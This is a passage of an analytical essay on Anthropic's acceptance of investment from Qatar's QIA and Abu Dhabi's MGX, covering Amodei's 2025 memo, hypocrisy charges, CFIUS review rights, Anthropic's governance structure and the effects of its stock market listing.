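The prime minister also presented projects and opportunities worth $60 billion over five years, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar unveils 5-year pipeline of $60bn projects, opportunities* (2026). That comes to $12 billion a year, compared with the $16.6 billion QIA spent worldwide in 2025. QIA is unlikely to pay for all of it, given the search for outside investors, and it is unclear how much would go to AI. If Doha Investment sells part of Qai, buyers will want to see Qai's accounts, and the sale would put a price on the company for the first time.

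## Should frontier labs take money from Gulf states?

Anthropic refused money from Saudi Arabia in early 2024, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. QIA bought its first stake in Anthropic within two months.

### The Saudi refusal and the FTX sale

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy estate put the stake up for sale to repay customers. Anthropic's founders had the right to challenge buyers. They told the bankers handling the sale that they would not accept Saudi money, and a source said that Anthropic executives had cited national security, according to CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024). The founders did not plan to object to other sovereign wealth funds,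 including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

ATIC Third International Investment, a Mubadala company, was the largest buyer when FTX's estate sold Anthropic shares. It paid $500 million for 16.6 million of the 29.5 million shares sold, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. That was 56% of the shares sold and about 38% of FTX's whole stake, a third of which the estate kept for later. If ATIC has kept its shares and Anthropic has split its stock only once since the sale, the stake was worth nearly $14 billion at the IPO price.

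The UAE therefore owned part of Anthropic more than a year before Amodei's memo. But those shares carried no voting rights, and the money went to FTX's estate. In 2025 Anthropic decided to ask Gulf states for capital itself, so it might want to ask them again.

### Amodei's argument

WIRED obtained the memo and reported its contents in July 2025. Amodei began by estimating the capital in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. This assumes that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and anyone who doubts that has little reason to accept the rest of his argument.

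He then distinguished money from data centres. Anthropic had opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf because they would give authoritarian governments leverage over a very powerful technology. He argued that a "purely financial" stake gives an investor a share of the profits but no such leverage. On this view, Anthropic can sell shares to QIA and still oppose building its largest computing clusters in Doha. The war with Iran has since added a practical reason for the distinction. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) discusses Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain as part of the region's vulnerability. An attack on Doha would not damage computers that Anthropic uses elsewhere.

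Amodei also addressed the objection that Anthropic was joining a race it had wanted the government to stop. He thought a company could argue for a ban and, if the ban failed, do what its rivals were doing. This is reasonable when the harm depends on what the whole industry does. For example, a company can support a carbon tax without paying one voluntarily. But the argument doesn't work if taking the money is wrong in itself. A company that benefits from the lack of a rule also has less reason to keep campaigning for one.

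Amodei conceded three drawbacks in the memo. Anthropic would be enriching "dictators", which he was not happy about, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Gulf investors would also gain soft power, meaning influence that comes from the hope of future money rather than from any formal right. And he expected people to call the company hypocritical.

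### Did Anthropic need the money?

The claim that Anthropic needed Gulf capital looks weaker now than it did in 2025. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. If the named investors had split Series F equally, QIA would have supplied less than 5% of it, a sum Anthropic could almost certainly have replaced.

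Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was only about $5 billion and the largest funding rounds were still to come. The money probably also helped Anthropic sign long contracts for computing, even while most of it was unspent.

The best evidence on the amount of Gulf money comes from MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-owned AI investment firm. MGX co-led Anthropic's Series G, joined Series H and bought more shares in the IPO. A spokesperson put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the close of the first trading day, as Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports. MGX has not said what it paid. If its average price was that of Series G, $25.91 after the split, the gain implies:

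$20bn / ($97.17 − $25.91) = about 281 million shares

Those shares would have cost about $7.3 billion. MGX invested more if it paid a higher average price, but at any plausible price it invested billions of dollars, far less than the $100 billion that Amodei saw in the region.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The criticism that Amodei predicted came quickly. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused him of putting money ahead of his conscience. A year later, Biddle (2026) made a more careful criticism in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, published by The Intercept, an American investigative news site. In May 2026 Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments would use it for repression. Biddle pointed out that the paper did not mention the government of Abu Dhabi, a part-owner of Anthropic that he called a repressive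 dictatorship.

Biddle grants that the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited. But he accuses Anthropic of a double standard, because it treats authoritarian rule as a danger when it writes about China and rarely mentions it in connection with its own shareholders. If the principle is that authoritarian states should not gain from AI, a profit of $20 billion violates it even if MGX never asks Anthropic for anything.

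Anthropic can answer that its principle concerns who builds and controls the technology. Its treatment of Chinese-owned companies fits that answer. In September 2025, the same week it announced QIA's first investment, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not offer its products. It argued that such states can force companies they control to share data or help their intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

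The two policies are consistent on control, because a Chinese-owned customer would get to use Claude, while QIA's shares give Qatar no new access to the models. But the rule doesn't depend only on how a country is governed, since Anthropic serves customers in Qatar and the UAE, which are both monarchies. Anthropic would have been more honest if it had said in the policy paper that it worries about America's adversaries in particular, and explained why it considers Gulf monarchies a smaller risk.

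### Is Qatar a different case?

Biddle's article is about the UAE, but the point about authoritarian rule also applies to Qatar. The Amir holds decisive power, political parties are illegal, and in 2024 the country abolished elections to its legislative council after holding them only once.

The security worries about MGX apply less to QIA. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). One of its founding partners is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that develops its own models. An investor with those connections could have uses for a lab's technical secrets. QIA's chairman runs a central bank, and Qai mainly sells computing power. These differences lower the risk but don't remove it, because QIA is still an arm of the state.

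Qatar's critics focus on its ties to Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. Qatar has hosted the group's political leaders since 2012 and sent hundreds of millions of dollars to Gaza while Hamas governed it. Critics such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that Qatar gave Hamas money and a safe haven while presenting itself as a neutral mediator. Qatari officials reply that they opened the Hamas office at the US government's request, that Israel approved the payments to Gaza, and that negotiators needed someone who could talk to Hamas about hostages and ceasefires.

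Defenders also point to Qatar's alliance with the United States. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the Middle East, and the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2022. In September 2025, a week after the Series F announcement, Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha. President Trump then signed an executive order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security.

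American officials have since agreed to let Qai buy up to 100,000 advanced chips. It would be odd for them to allow this and then treat a small, passive shareholding in Anthropic as a security threat. But the US government has its own interest in Qatar's money. Qatar has promised enormous investments in the United States and gave the government a Boeing 747 for use as Air Force One, so critics can fairly ask whether officials based the approval on Qatar's conduct or on its money.

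Qatar's ties to Hamas have not kept QIA out of American technology. The Information's *Qatar’s Hamas Ties Could Thwart $475 Billion Investing Ambition* raised that possibility when Mansoor Al-Mahmoud still ran the fund, but QIA has since joined funding rounds at both Anthropic and xAI.

The argument that the Anthropic shares finance Qatar's foreign policy is also weak. The stake is probably a very small part of the fund, and Qatar could afford to host Hamas long before Anthropic existed. The moral objection to doing business with the state remains, regardless of the stake's size.

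### What rights would give an investor influence?

Investors in private companies often negotiate rights beyond their shares, and these rights matter more than a fraction of a percent in ownership. They also help determine whether the US government can intervene. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. A 2018 law also lets it review some non-controlling stakes.

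The company has to work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Frontier labs probably qualify, though this depends partly on which of their technologies need an export licence. The investor also has to obtain at least one of the rights marked "yes" here:

| What the investor gets | What it could do with it | Can CFIUS review a non-controlling stake because of it? |
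|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Vote on strategy, budgets and the choice of chief executive | Yes |
| Board observer | Attend meetings and read board papers, without a vote | Yes |
| Non-public technical information | Learn how the lab trains or secures its models | Yes |
| A say in decisions about critical technology or sensitive data, including a veto | Block or shape a product, a sale or a security measure | Yes |
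| Financial reports | Judge how the business is doing | No |
| Ordinary voting shares | Vote at shareholder meetings | No |

A "purely financial" stake in Amodei's sense would fall in the last two rows, and CFIUS normally has no power to review such a stake, even if the buyer is a foreign government. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so it may have looked at QIA's purchases without the public knowing.

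None of QIA's announcements mention a board seat or any other special right. GuruFocus' *Qatar Just Crashed the AI Party* lists "hands-off governance" among the fund's attractions for start-ups, along with introductions to customers in the Gulf. Those introductions could still give QIA influence, since a lab that wins Qatari customers through the fund has more to lose from a dispute with it. In February 2026, EnterpriseAM said it was unclear whether MGX's backing of AI companies came with a board seat.

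### Why QIA's votes count for little

Since the IPO, no outside shareholder has been able to elect an Anthropic director by voting its shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that holds a special class of stock, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders with general voting rights elect the other three, but a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of those votes. All Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%, as Zinner explains.

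This makes even a large financial stake weak. Suppose MGX has the 281 million shares from the calculation above, all in Class A:

281 million / 7.73 billion × 49.9% = 1.8% of the general vote

If QIA invested $600 million in Series F and nothing afterward, it would have about 0.3%. Neither could elect a director the founders opposed, even with the support of every other Class A holder. Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic and generally have no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

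An investor also can't buy a seat on Anthropic's trust, because the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, which gives directors a legal basis for refusing a profitable request. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but QIA belongs to neither group.

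These rules protect Anthropic against a hostile vote. They offer much less protection against soft power, because executives who need cash may want to please a wealthy investor no matter who elected the board.

### Has Gulf money changed what labs do?

No public evidence shows that QIA or MGX has asked Anthropic to change a policy, or that Anthropic has changed one to please them. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper is the closest available evidence of whether Gulf money has influenced the company, but it is inconclusive. The paper argues against authoritarian AI even though Anthropic had already taken money from two Gulf states. But it directs that argument at China and doesn't mention Anthropic's Gulf shareholders, which is also consistent with not wanting to offend them.

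Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how it behaves under pressure from elsewhere. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a "supply-chain risk" in response. *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports that some investors disagreed with Amodei and others backed him. Two large venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. Anthropic had not given in when Mathews wrote in March, despite the risk to its business. Mathews expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 others. She does not name any Gulf fund among those who tried to influence the company.

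OpenAI comes closer to the pattern that worried Amodei. MGX has invested in it repeatedly, and OpenAI is a leading partner in Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project in Abu Dhabi with G42. The same state provides capital and hosts computing power. But OpenAI needs vast amounts of computing power and may have wanted the project anyway, and the US government supported it, so the overlap does not prove that the investment led to the project.

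A comparable deal for QIA would be one between Anthropic and Qai. Qai needs foreign customers, Anthropic needs more computing power, and QIA owns shares in Anthropic and all of Qai. If Anthropic rented a large cluster in Doha, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether QIA's investments had influenced the decision. No such deal is publicly known.

### What the stock market listing changes

Amodei's worry about soft power depended on future funding rounds. A private lab that raises money every few months has to keep a limited number of very rich investors interested, while a listed company can sell new shares to anyone. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered close to seven times as many shares as Anthropic's IPO offered. With that much demand, the company could turn down a Gulf fund and still raise the same amount.

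Anthropic is also under less immediate pressure to raise money. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private sale, on top of the $131 billion it already had. That would give it nearly $250 billion, while its contracts require payments of about $70.7 billion by the end of September 2027, according to Zinner. Its longer-term commitments are roughly $900 billion, and it may need outside capital again if its revenue disappoints. Gulf funds would then be among the few investors able to provide very large sums, and they would regain some of their soft power.

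For now, suppliers can put more pressure on Anthropic than QIA can. Several of the chip and cloud companies that bought stock alongside the IPO also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them.

The listing has also taken away the right to challenge buyers, which Anthropic's founders used in 2024 to keep Saudi Arabia out of the FTX sale. A Saudi fund can now buy Anthropic shares on Nasdaq like anyone else, and CFIUS would normally have no grounds to review the purchase unless the fund gained control or special rights.
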